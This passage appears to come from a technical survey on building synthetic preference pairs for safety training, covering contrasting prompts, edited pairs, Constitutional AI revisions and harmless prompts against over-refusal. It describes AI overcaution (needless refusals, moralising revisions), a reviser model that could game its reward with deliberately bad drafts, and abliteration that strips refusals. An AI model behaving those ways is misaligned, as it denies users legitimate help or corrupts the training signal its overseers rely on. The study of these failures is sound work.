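The main alternative was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model compares two responses to the same prompt. In one example, a user wanted to spread a damaging accusation. Both sampled responses helped the user, and the judge gave one of them a 58% chance of being better. About 60% of the judge's labels were even closer to 50%. For the same conversation, the positive prompt produced a warning about the consequences and the negative prompt produced encouragement.

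The benefit of a clearer difference is easy to calculate. Suppose a label is right with probability q. At the start of training the two scores are equal, so every pair has a pull of 0.5. A right label pushes the reward model towards the better response and a wrong label pushes it away. The average push is

0.5·q − 0.5·(1 − q) = 0.5·(2q − 1)

Wrong labels therefore shrink the push by a factor of 2q − 1. They also limit the gap between the scores. If the reward model can't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, its loss is lowest when its predicted probability equals q, which corresponds to a score gap of ln[q/(1 − q)].

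| Share of labels that are right | Average push, relative to perfect labels | Final score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2.94 |

If the errors are random, it takes 4.5 pairs at 60% accuracy to move the reward model as far in the right direction, on average, as one pair at 95%. If a judge always makes the same kind of mistake, the reward model learns the mistake as a preference, and collecting more pairs doesn't help.

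The real labels were much less accurate than 95%. Yang and colleagues checked them with a separate reward model trained on human preferences.

| Labels | Harmlessness, 7B | Harmlessness, 30B | Helpfulness, 7B | Helpfulness, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 44% | 46% | 56% | 66% |
| Contrasting prompts | 54% | 60% | 68% | 74% |

The checker was itself unreliable, because it learned from Anthropic's workers, who made many errors. If it were always right, the judge's harmlessness labels would have pushed the reward model in the wrong direction on average, and even the 30B model's harmlessness labels from contrasting prompts would have pushed it in the right direction only a fifth as strongly as perfect labels. If the checker was right 75% of the time and its errors were independent of the labels' errors, 60% agreement would mean that 70% of the labels were right.

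### The cost is fewer close comparisons

Yang and colleagues analyse the trade-off with a simple model in an appendix. Each response has a true quality, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre set by the prompt. A judge estimates each response's quality with a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 1.

When both responses come from the same prompt, this judge is right on 75% of all pairs but only 52.8% of close pairs, whose true qualities differ by at most 0.2. If the positive prompt's curve is centred 3 units above the negative prompt's, the positive response is the better one in 57.4% of close pairs, so the automatic label is right that often.

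The same assumptions give the other figures in this table, including those for a much more accurate judge.

| Source of the labels | Right overall | Close pairs as a share of all pairs | Right on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with an error of 1 | 75% | 11% | 53% |
| Contrasting prompts, 3 units apart | 98% | 1% | 57% |
| Judge with an error of 0.1 | 97% | 11% | 74% |

Contrasting prompts produce accurate labels mainly because they avoid difficult pairs. The reward model's training data then contains many pairs that contrast a warning with open encouragement, but few that contrast a curt refusal with a useful one, or two partial answers that differ in one dangerous detail. Once the model ranks the easy pairs by a wide margin, they have almost no effect on its weights. During reinforcement learning, it has to rank responses from an improving assistant, which are often close in quality.

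Yang and colleagues suggest using less strongly opposed prompts with larger models to bring the responses closer together. They did not test this, since they used the same prompts for both model sizes.

### The advantage shrank with a larger model

To compare the methods, Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B as the assistant for every method and changed only the data. People then compared 200 pairs of answers on an eight-point scale. The two methods' scores add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. The harmlessness results below list RLCD's score first.

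| RLCD compared with | Data from the 7B model | Data from the 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-7B | 5.44 to 3.56 | 5.59 to 3.41 |
| Training on AI-judged pairs | 5.62 to 3.38 | 4.71 to 4.29 |
| Imitating only the positive responses | 4.51 to 4.49 | 4.80 to 4.20 |

RLCD's lead over judged pairs fell from 2.24 points to 0.42, but its lead over the untrained model rose slightly, so the gap shrank because the judged pairs got better. The remaining lead may be due to chance. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2, the standard error of the average would be 0.14, and RLCD's average of 4.71 would be only 1.5 standard errors above a tie.

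The last row gives mixed evidence for RLCD. With the 7B model, human raters found that imitating only the good responses worked about as well as RLCD for harmlessness, but GPT-4 preferred RLCD in about 70% of these comparisons.

Another experiment kept the contrasting responses but had LLaMA relabel them. GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained on the automatic labels 86% of the time when the 7B model relabelled the responses, but only 55% of the time when the 30B model did. For story outlines, it preferred the model trained on the 30B model's labels 64% of the time. LLaMA-7B could apparently write a better and a worse answer more reliably than it could tell them apart, while the 30B model was about as good at both.

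But a larger judge doesn't solve the problem of responses that are too alike. *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a 34B chat model to generate general-purpose pairs. A model trained with DPO on the chat model's own judgements of similar responses ranked only 53.2% of test pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. A model trained on RLCD-style pairs ranked 62.3% correctly.

RLCD writes contrasting prompts and skips the judge, but these two choices don't have to go together. The case for skipping the judge depended on judges as weak as LLaMA-7B, and current models are far better. Contrasting prompts are still useful because they give a good judge a real difference to assess.

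### What deliberately bad answers teach

Yang and colleagues published a random sample of their pairs, which shows how automatic labels go wrong. When a user asked how to vandalise a mailbox, the 30B model's response to the positive prompt offered to help in "lots of ways" but said it couldn't be specific. The response to the negative prompt called the request unethical, immoral and illegal, but the program rejected it even though it was the only one that objected. In another conversation, a user made prejudiced remarks about fat people, and the program again rejected the response to the negative prompt, which was a kind reply about stigma.

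Correctly ordered pairs can be misleading too. In the conversation about the accusation, the 30B model's positive response told the user to "stop being a horrible human being" and then turned the accusation on the user. The negative response promised to plant the claim in the news media and to recruit people close to the victim to confirm it. The positive response is less harmful, but a good assistant wouldn't write either. A reward model could learn from such pairs that insulting the user is acceptable and that harmful answers sound gleeful. Real harmful answers are often calm and professional, so a reward model that relies on a gleeful tone to detect harm would miss them.

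The bad response is also unlike what the assistant in training would produce, since no user will ask it for a "toxic response". The assistant's typical failures, such as giving slightly too much detail, may never appear in the pairs.

The risk with the chosen answers is repetition. In 10,000-word samples of answers to the harmlessness prompts, 95% of three-word sequences were distinct for untrained LLaMA-7B, compared with 66% for the RLCD assistant trained on the 7B model's data. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower figure to repetitive refusals.

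A safety-trained generator may also refuse to write the bad answer. If the negative instruction has no effect on 40% of prompts, the labels on those pairs are random, and an average push of 0.9 falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The damage is greater if the negative prompt produces an appropriate refusal while the positive prompt produces a partial answer to a harmful request, because the labels on those pairs are consistently wrong.

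In *PopAlign*, Wang and colleagues measured how often contrasting prompts produced the intended order, using 200 pairs for each method.

| How the prompts create the contrast | Intended order, according to GPT-4 | According to PairRM, a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions, as in RLCD | 75.5% | 56.5% |
| Good and bad examples | 76.5% | 65.5% |
| The model first works out how to answer well or badly | 91.5% | 85.5% |

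They think fixed descriptions create the same contrast for every request, whereas planning first adapts the contrast to the request. The prompts were mostly general, so the figures may not apply to red-team prompts. A more carefully planned bad answer is also likely to be more realistic, though for safety data this means the model produces more capable harmful text.

### Checking the label or replacing the bad prompt

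One successor, *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), reuses the two prompts to check each pair. It calculates how much more likely each response is under the positive prompt than under the negative one, expressed as a log-ratio. The pair's score is the difference between the two log-ratios. DPO then requires a wider gap between the two responses when the pair's score is higher.

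On pairs that Llama 2 7B wrote itself, this score matched human labels 79.4% of the time. Asking the same model directly which response was better gave 56.8% agreement, and asking GPT-4 gave 87.4%. But on responses from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the score matched human labels only 51.0% of the time. A reward model trained on contrasting prompts learns exactly this log-ratio if it fits the labels perfectly, so it may also be unreliable on responses from other sources.

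More recent work often drops the deliberately bad response. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger teacher model a written list of character traits and uses its responses as the chosen ones. The rejected responses come from the student model without special instructions, so they are realistic and on-policy, and no judge is needed. But the chosen and rejected responses come from different models, which can bring back the shortcuts of strong-weak pairs.

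Prompting for a trait can also exaggerate it. Maiya and colleagues trained models to play characters, then trained them further on text the models had written themselves. They compared these with the same models merely prompted to play the characters. A judge model rated the trained version more coherent in 89% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and 93% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 57% for Gemma 3 4B, which seemed to exaggerate less when prompted. The characters included sarcastic and poetic ones, so this is only indirect evidence about exaggeration in safety pairs.

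*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses one set of weights as both teacher and student. Only the teacher receives the written traits. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions on the student's own responses, so the method needs no preference pairs.

Other recent projects keep the contrasting instructions but check the outputs. For safe prompts, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses refusal templates to create over-refusals as rejected responses, then filters the results. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had Qwen3.5-9B answer 3,020 prompts under direct, cautious and strongly restrictive instructions. All three instructions ended with the same request to stay under roughly 300 words, which follows RLCD's second rule by limiting differences in length.

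Lyu and Rahmani's prompts included both harmless and harmful requests, so no single instruction could always produce the chosen response. A restrictive answer might be right for a request for weapons instructions and wrong for a history question. They therefore labelled the responses afterwards, using fixed rules and a larger model's description of each prompt and response. When the same larger model judged 443 of the pairs directly, it reversed 93 labels, or 21%. Either set of labels could contain errors, but the disagreement shows that contrasting instructions don't make the right label obvious.

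### Changing one attribute by editing

Two separately written responses will always differ in many ways. Editing one response to make the other gives more control over how they differ. In the two-feature example, suppose both responses open with the same apology, but an edit has replaced the harmless advice in one with working instructions. Refusal wording is then equal in both responses and cancels out of the score gap, so the first training step raises the weight on harmlessness from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the weight on refusal wording at 0.

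D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues tested edited pairs on general tasks in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote an answer and GPT-4 Turbo improved it with as few changes as possible. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers from scratch and judged pairs of Llama's own answers. The table gives the change in score on two versions of a difficult benchmark, at the best of 18 checkpoints. APO-zero is a variant of DPO that explicitly makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

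| Chosen and rejected responses | DPO, June 2024 version | DPO, August 2024 version | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision over original | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| New GPT-4 Turbo answer over Llama's | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |
| Better of two Llama answers | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |

The first two rows use the same strong model for the chosen answers, so the large gap between them is good evidence that uncontrolled differences do harm. The evidence that edits beat judged samples is weaker, because the result depends on the training method. With ordinary DPO, judged samples did better on both versions of the test.

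Edits can introduce new shortcuts. If GPT-4 Turbo revises every chosen response, the phrases it uses most often predict the label. The revisions also didn't prevent length from increasing, as the model's answers were 966 characters longer on average after DPO on them. One remedy would be to improve some bad responses and damage some good ones, so that the editor's style appears in both chosen and rejected responses.

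In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model rewrites an answer to worsen one attribute while changing the others as little as possible, though according to the paper such rewrites are imperfect. In *RM-Distiller* (2026), a teacher model explains why a response lost, then refines it to create a closely matched pair, with the aim of removing shortcuts based on length, format and style.

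Edits can also test a reward model. *DynaCF* rewrites the chosen response in a more neutral style without changing its meaning, then checks whether the reward model still prefers it. If no valid rewrite is available, the method records a sensitivity of zero, so a pair that is hard to rewrite looks free of shortcuts.

All these methods depend on the quality of the edits. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two judge models grade each edit from 1 to 10 on whether it adds or removes the intended trait and preserves everything else. Safety pairs need this kind of check because it is hard to change how harmful a response is without changing something else. Deleting the dangerous step from a set of instructions also makes them shorter and less specific, so a reward model could learn to score vague answers higher. A cleaner edit would replace the step with harmless detail of similar length.

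## Building pairs from critiques and revisions

A model can also create two versions to compare by writing a response, criticising it and rewriting it. The method comes from *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai and colleagues tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm. The "constitution" was a short list of written principles.

### One answer, four rewrites

The loop starts with a helpful-only model, which will usually comply with a harmful request:

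1. The model answers a red-team prompt.
2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random. Each principle has one instruction for criticising a response and one for rewriting it.
3. The model writes a critique of its answer.
4. The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique.
5. The program puts the new answer in place of the old one, draws another principle and returns to step 3.

Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, producing about 731,000 revisions. Human red-teamers had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a pretrained language model generated the other 140,335 from examples. The model revising the responses sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision, so the researchers added worked examples to its instructions.

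They published one full chain, in which a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught.

| Version | Words | Point of the critique before it | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | – | Practical advice on stealing |
| Revision 1 | 37 | The answer helps someone commit a crime | Advice against theft, with a pointer to food banks and assistance programs |
| Revision 2 | 42 | The response is "perfect" | Nearly the same text |
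| Revision 3 | 54 | The response should discourage theft more strongly | The same advice, plus the harm theft causes and a plea not to commit a crime |
| Revision 4 | 51 | Talk of illegality may be too intense for young children | No mention of the law, plus a reminder to be ethical and respectful |

The first rewrite made nearly all the useful changes. The second critique listed no problems, but the loop had no way to stop early, so the model rewrote the answer anyway. By the fourth round it was adapting the answer for children, though nobody had mentioned any. Bai and colleagues found more generally that the first revision often removed most of the harmful content and later ones made only minor improvements.

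### Harmlessness rose while helpfulness fell

Preference models trained on human comparisons scored each version. Harmlessness scores rose steadily over the four revisions, while helpfulness scores fell. A preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons also gave the later revisions higher scores.

Some of the lost helpfulness is intended, since the most helpful answer to someone planning a theft would help them steal. The rise in harmlessness is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues warn that these scores become less calibrated at high values, and the harmlessness comparisons came from the period when workers were rewarding evasion. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the third revision was safer than the first.

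Critiques mattered mostly for small models. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly, small models' revisions scored lower on harmlessness, but large models' scored about the same. The 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. It was probably responding mainly to the instruction to rewrite. The researchers kept the critiques because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

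Using more principles didn't raise the scores either. Bai and colleagues expected it to make the revisions more varied, but they didn't measure this.

### The revisions were not the original preference pairs

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The fine-tuned model then wrote two new answers to each red-team prompt, and a judge model chose the less harmful one. The preference model learned about harmlessness from these pairs, not from pairs of originals and revisions.

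Later work often merges the two stages. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) credits the Anthropic paper with the idea of building a preference dataset from the revisions. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says the original method used critique and revision only for reward modelling, which is nearly the opposite of what it did.

In Anthropic's version, both answers come from a model already trained on revisions, so both may be decent refusals and the judge has to find a difference between them. In the later version, the revision is automatically labeled as chosen and the original as rejected. The contrast is usually larger, but the label is set in advance and may be wrong.

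Hugging Face had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer about 42,600 red-team prompts from HH-RLHF, then criticise and revise its answers. The team trained the Mistral 7B base model to imitate 21,300 of the revisions, along with general conversations, then applied DPO to preference pairs made from the other 21,300 results. To measure safety, they counted acceptable answers to ten prompts under four conditions.

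| Training | Prompt alone | With a safety instruction | With a jailbreak | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constitutional data | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Imitating revisions | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Imitating revisions, then DPO on the pairs | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

With only ten prompts, a model that failed on a quarter of such requests would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. The prompts also came from a held-out part of the same dataset, so they don't show how the model handles unfamiliar requests. But the preference pairs made no visible difference even under the jailbreak, where the model had plenty of room to improve. The team found no significant loss of helpfulness on a general conversation test, but did not test for over-refusal.

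### Imitation can teach what the pairs leave out

*Reflect* contains a more direct comparison. GPT-4.1-mini drafted answers with a list of principles in its prompt, then rated each draft from 1 to 5 on every principle. It revised a draft only if any rating fell below 3. Bell and colleagues used the results to train the same model in two ways and tested it without the principles in its prompt.

| Training | Average adherence to the principles, out of 5 |
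|---|---|
| None | 1.68 |
| DPO on 1,364 pairs, revision over draft | 1.70 |
| Imitating 1,664 revisions | 4.60 |

Part of this gap may come from the settings, since the learning-rate multiplier for DPO was a twentieth of the one for imitation. Another possible cause is that a draft and its revision probably followed many of the same principles, because the model had already seen them when it wrote the draft. Whatever the two versions share cancels out of the difference in their scores, so neither DPO nor a reward model learns to favour it. But imitation makes everything in the revision more likely, including what was already in the draft.

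The result says less about pairs whose originals are plainly harmful, because the principles in *Reflect* were deliberately unusual and included avoiding anthropocentrism.

### When the original was safe or the revision wasn't

A revision-over-original pair teaches the intended lesson about safety only if the original is harmful and the revision is harmless. Neither is guaranteed.

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which the original response was already harmless. A user asked about history's most effective bank robbers, and Llama 3-8B began a list with John Dillinger. The model then generated a critique that identified no offensive content but described the question as seeming to glorify criminals. The revised response began with remarks about the severity of crime. Zhang used such revisions only as examples to imitate. If this revision were instead paired with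 the original and labeled as preferred, the pair would train a reward model to score moral commentary above harmless historical information.

The worked examples that guide the reviser can encourage this. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a user wants ideas for pranking a boss. The original answer includes some fraud, such as fake emails asking for money, but also suggests a humorous email signature. The example's revision removes every prank and only warns about the harm pranks can do. Because the same examples guide thousands of revisions, an example that removes harmless suggestions can affect much of the dataset.

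Revisions can also stay harmful. Hugging Face tried a second constitution that asked for sarcastic refusals. In one result, the model mocked a would-be shoplifter but still recommended going at night, when fewer people are around.

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for both problems. It compares four rounds of the Constitutional AI loop with a single round in which the model criticised its answer against relevant articles of the French penal code. Both methods revised answers to 1,000 adversarial prompts, and GPT-5 judged whether each version was harmful.

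| Model | Originals harmful | Still harmful after Constitutional AI | Still harmful after Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

Delage and colleagues didn't train on these revisions, but the figures indicate what a preference dataset built from them would contain. For Gemini with the Constitutional AI loop, at most 62.3% of pairs could go from a harmful original to a harmless revision. If every harmful revision came from a harmful original, as most probably did, the share would be 62.3 − 14.5 = 47.8%, and about half the pairs would lack the intended contrast.

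Statutory AI produced fewer harmful revisions and took less than half the time, but the law may not explain all of the difference. Its revision instruction also prohibited harmful content in fictional or creative contexts, which are often used to disguise adversarial requests. A fairer test would give both methods the same revision instruction.

The most reliable filter is to have an independent judge grade the two versions separately, and to keep a pair only if the original is harmful and the revision is not. Filters that take less work rely on the critic. In *Reflect*, the rating threshold keeps good drafts from being revised. Lambert, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions Technical Report*, required the critic to confirm that a violation had occurred before explaining it. They had models play both sides of a conversation and steered them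 towards breaking a principle, but only 25–35% of the conversations broke one. Revising all of them would have produced mostly pairs in which the original had nothing to correct.

Small changes to the critic's instructions also help. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) found in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* that telling the critic to recommend a refusal "if necessary" helped prevent needless changes to harmless answers.

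Developers can still use some failed revisions. If a judge confirms that the original response was harmless and the revision only added a lecture, they can reverse the label so that the original is preferred.

### Moralising, boilerplate and length

Revisions also share habits that have little to do with safety. Suppose a reward model sees only one feature, a closing piece of moral advice. Pairs in which both responses have it, or neither does, have no effect on its weight. If n₊ pairs have the advice only in the chosen response and n₋ only in the rejected one, the weight that fits best is

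w = ln(n₊ / n₋)

If revising adds such advice in 450 pairs and removes it in 5, the weight is ln 90 = 4.5. A full reward model would split the credit between the advice and the removal of harm, but the pairs may contain little evidence about the correct split. Lopsided counts are likely when the instructions ask the model to address the user's bad assumptions but never to cut unneeded advice.

Later revisions make this worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured the similarity of two responses by dividing the number of distinct tokens they share by the number that appear in either. By the same measure, but counting words instead of tokens, the original shoplifting answer and its first revision are only 13% similar, because a refusal keeps almost nothing from criminal instructions. The first and second revisions are 85% similar.

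If the third revision were labeled as preferred over the first, the pair would compare two harmless answers that differ mainly in how strongly they condemn theft. Developers can avoid this by stopping at the first revision that passes a harm check and by not assuming that later revisions are better.

Length is harder to control. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for its judged pairs that removes any pair in which one response has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The original shoplifting answer has 2.5 times as many words as the first revision and at least 1.7 times as many as any other revision. The same limit, applied to words, would discard all four pairs that prefer a revision to the original. Detailed instructions for a crime are often much longer than a refusal, so a strict filter can remove the clearest safety contrasts. It may be better to ask the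 reviser for an answer of similar length, or to balance the dataset so that the shorter response wins about as often as the longer one.

Boilerplate in the revisions is easier to remove. Hugging Face found that some revisions opened with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response", which could let a reward model identify the preferred response from its first few words. The team added worked examples to discourage these openings.

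Noise in the revisions may also have caused a more dramatic failure, in which some outputs ended in a loop of polite goodbyes. Zhang followed Anthropic's two-stage design with Llama 3-8B, using GPT-4o as the judge and DPO for the second stage. The rate of successful attacks on a set of harmful requests fell from 71% to 42%. But the average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn. Zhang attributed the loop to repeated emojis in the revisions used for imitation. This is plausible, but Zhang did not test it by training a version without them.

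*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a later Stanford student project by Zhang, cleaned the data first. GPT-4o-mini removed repeated sentences, emojis and broken fragments, under instructions not to change whether a response refused. DPO on 9,844 cleaned pairs ran smoothly, and the share of pairs the model ranked correctly rose from 0.316 to 0.676. The low starting figure means little, because DPO begins with a score gap of zero on every pair. Zhang also didn't test the finished model for safety, helpfulness or repetition, so the project doesn't show that cleaning prevents the collapse.

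Zhang cleaned both responses in each preference pair, which is still worth copying. In a dataset that prefers revisions to originals, cleaning only the revisions would make tidiness another sign of the chosen response.

### Harms that the critic misses

Chacón Menke and Tan tested how well small models criticise their own answers. They took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and suppressed the internal direction associated with refusing, a technique called abliteration. The models then answered 90 harmful requests from HarmBench, criticised their answers and revised them.

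The two Llama-based models improved the most. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some of the critiques included suggestions for improving a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem, but then added warnings and kept the harmful content. A preference pair made from such a revision would teach a reward model to score dangerous instructions higher when they include a warning.

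The technique for removing refusals may have impaired some critics' judgement. Qwen's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing. It almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong, although it still did fairly well on multiple-choice safety questions. A model that readily writes harmful original responses may therefore be poor at critiquing them, at least when the question is open-ended.

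Different models can write the critiques and the revisions. Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4 for the critiques because the open models of the time couldn't write stable ones, and used the open models for the revisions. Their two datasets that prefer the revision to the original contain 37,952 and 23,262 pairs.

Even a stronger critic misses some kinds of harm. Like the graders in automated red-teaming, it can leave a whole kind out of the dataset or let harmful answers through as chosen responses.

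Delage and colleagues reduce this risk by telling the critic which laws might apply. But they cover only five themes, including fraud, violence and discrimination, and excluded prompts on other themes from the main test. Lawful answers can also be harmful, and other countries have different laws. Relying on the law also made early revisions so strict and detached that the researchers had to ask for empathy.

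Developers can check a critic the same way they check a grader, by having people read a sample of the answers it approved in each harm category.

### Training a model to revise

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to critique and revise its own answers. The model drafts an answer and decides whether to keep or revise it. If it revises, it writes a critique and a new answer in the same output. It first learns this format from examples in which GPT-4.1 made the decisions and wrote the critiques and revisions. The draft was kept in a third of these examples.

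Reinforcement learning then improves the skill. A judge model compares each revision with the model's own draft, and the model earns reward if the revision wins. This reward alone would encourage the model to write bad drafts that are easy to improve, so the judge also compares each draft with one from the untrained model, and a worse draft loses reward. Revision-over-original datasets need a similar check, because worse originals make the contrast larger without making the chosen responses better.

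The researchers trained five models and tested them on principles not used in training. With Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, the trained models won 82.5–94.7% of comparisons against untrained models when both had the principles in their prompts, and 66.8–86.9% when the untrained models were also prompted to criticise and revise their answers.

One of them also won about 77% of comparisons with a copy of the same model trained by Constitutional AI. That copy had learned a fixed set of principles, so the result mainly shows that Reflect-Reasoning adapts better to new ones. Without special instructions, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 7.5% both with and without the training, so the result doesn't show greater resistance to harmful requests.

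Some of the familiar biases remained. Across the four models with reported revision rates, the trained versions revised 96.7% of their drafts on average, compared with 57.2% for the prompted versions. Many test prompts were adversarial, so some of these revisions were probably needed, but the trained versions almost never kept a draft as it was.

The final answers were also about twice as long as those from prompted revision, despite a length penalty. When both methods revised and the trained model's answer was no longer than the prompted one, Mistral and Tülu still won about three quarters of comparisons. Olmo 3 7B won only 45%, down from 55% without this length restriction, though the 45% comes from just 62 comparisons.

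The refusals improved more clearly. The share of refusals that gave neither an explanation nor an alternative based on the principles fell from 18.1% in the untrained models to 7.5%. The share that offered such an alternative rose from 66.4% to 91.1%.

In one training example, the draft curtly refuses to help promote separatist activities, and the revision also refuses but suggests peaceful, lawful forms of advocacy. The two responses would make a good preference pair, though Bell and colleagues don't build a preference dataset from such examples. Because both responses refuse, a reward model couldn't rank them by detecting a refusal and would have to learn from what the revision adds.

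## Adding harmless prompts so that refusing can lose

A pair in which both responses refuse can teach a reward model what a good refusal looks like, but not when to refuse. The assistant should decline nearly all red-team prompts, so adding more of them gives the reward model little evidence against refusing everything. The lack of such evidence helped make Anthropic's early assistants evasive.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, show how far refusing can spread to harmless requests. They trained an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests, with no harmless examples in the data. On harmless versions of the same requests, which kept the topic and most of the wording, its refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 100%. On looser rewrites, which dropped several of the original details, the rate rose from 2.0% to 96.4%. The model learned by imitation, without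 a reward model, but a reward model trained only on red-team prompts gets equally one-sided evidence.

The usual remedy is to add harmless prompts for which the chosen response is a useful answer and the rejected response is an over-refusal.

### What harmless pairs do to the two weights

In the two-feature example, the score was r = a·h + b·f, where h marks harmless content and f marks refusal wording. Suppose half the pairs now have harmless prompts. Both responses to these prompts are harmless, so h cancels. Refusal wording appears only in the rejected response, so its difference is −1. Every pair has a pull of 0.5 at the start, which gives these average pushes:

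push on a = ½ × 0.5 × 1 + ½ × 0.5 × 0 = 0.25

push on b = ½ × 0.5 × 1 + ½ × 0.5 × (−1) = 0

With red-team prompts alone, both pushes were 0.5. With harmless prompts added, the reward model learns about harmful content half as fast, but the first step no longer gives refusals a bonus.

The weight on refusal wording then drops slightly below zero. After one step of size 1, the harmful prompts have a score gap of 0.25 and a pull of 0.44, while the harmless ones still have a gap of 0 and a pull of 0.5. As training continues, the weights approach a ratio of 2 to −1. The table compares weights in that ratio with the earlier ones.

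| Response | Red-team prompts only (a = 2, b = 2) | Half harmless prompts (a = 4, b = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 4 | 2 |
| Useful answer, harmless | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful content behind an apology | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful content, plainly given | 0 | 0 |

A refusal still beats harmful content, and a useful answer now beats a refusal. An apology no longer makes harmful content look better.

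### The safety pairs for Nemotron 3 Nano

NVIDIA used both kinds of pair for its open model Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025. The harmful prompts came from four public datasets, two covering kinds of harmful content and two covering common jailbreak techniques. One of the content datasets also supplied the safe prompts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes how the responses were produced.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
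|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe reply, written with extra instructions around the prompt | An unsafe completion, obtained by disguising the request or by asking directly |
| Safe | The model's ordinary answer | An over-refusal, written under a template that calls for a refusal |

The extra instructions vary with the prompt. For self-harm, for example, they encourage the model to mention a suicide prevention helpline.

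Five open models wrote responses of both kinds. A content-safety classifier and other filters kept only safe responses as candidates for the chosen side and only unsafe completions or over-refusals for the rejected side. For each prompt, a program then drew one response at random from each side.

These pairs helped train a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning about two responses before scoring and ranking them. Its other training data came from human preferences about general conversations. This model doesn't use the Bradley-Terry loss, so the pushes calculated above don't apply to it exactly, but it still learns from which response in each pair is labeled better.

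The filters can undo some of the benefit of pooling five models. If one model never writes an unsafe completion, its responses to harmful prompts appear only as chosen responses, and so does its style.

The safety classifier also fails to filter out unnecessary refusals of safe prompts, because those refusals are themselves safe. If a model's ordinary answer is a refusal, the classifier will accept it as a chosen response, and the pair will compare two refusals unless another filter removes it. The template-written refusals may also be blunter than the over-refusals that assistants produce on their own, such as an answer with one useful sentence among many warnings.

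The design makes sense, but NVIDIA reports no test of leaving out either the harmful or the safe prompts, so its benefit is unmeasured. NVIDIA also doesn't give the number of these pairs or the ratio of harmful to safe prompts.

For its next model, NVIDIA wrote new prompts to provoke over-refusals and added a reinforcement learning task to reduce them, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The paper lists human preference datasets in the reward model's training data, but no synthetic safety pairs. The reward model instead follows written principles on safety topics.

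### Prompts that only look harmful

The choice of harmless prompts matters because a reward model scores each response together with its prompt. It can learn to prefer refusals only when the prompt has certain features, and those features may not be the ones that make a request harmful.

Suppose every harmful prompt contains an alarming word such as "kill". Let d be 1 for prompts with such a word and 0 for the rest, and add a third term to the score:

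r = a·h + b·f + c·f·d

If the harmless prompts are about recipes and homework, d is always 0. These prompts cancel the first push on b but don't affect c, which rises to 0.25. When a user then asks how to kill a frozen program, a refusal scores 0.25 higher than a useful answer. If the harmless prompts also contain alarming words, the pushes on c cancel too.

*Borderline prompts* resemble harmful ones but deserve a helpful answer, so including them creates comparisons that a refusal can lose. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta collected them alongside adversarial prompts and used both in imitation training and in DPO. Workers at outside vendors supplied most of the safety data. They made errors and were inconsistent, particularly where the policy was subtle, so Meta built AI tools to help check their work. The company found that quality mattered more than quantity.

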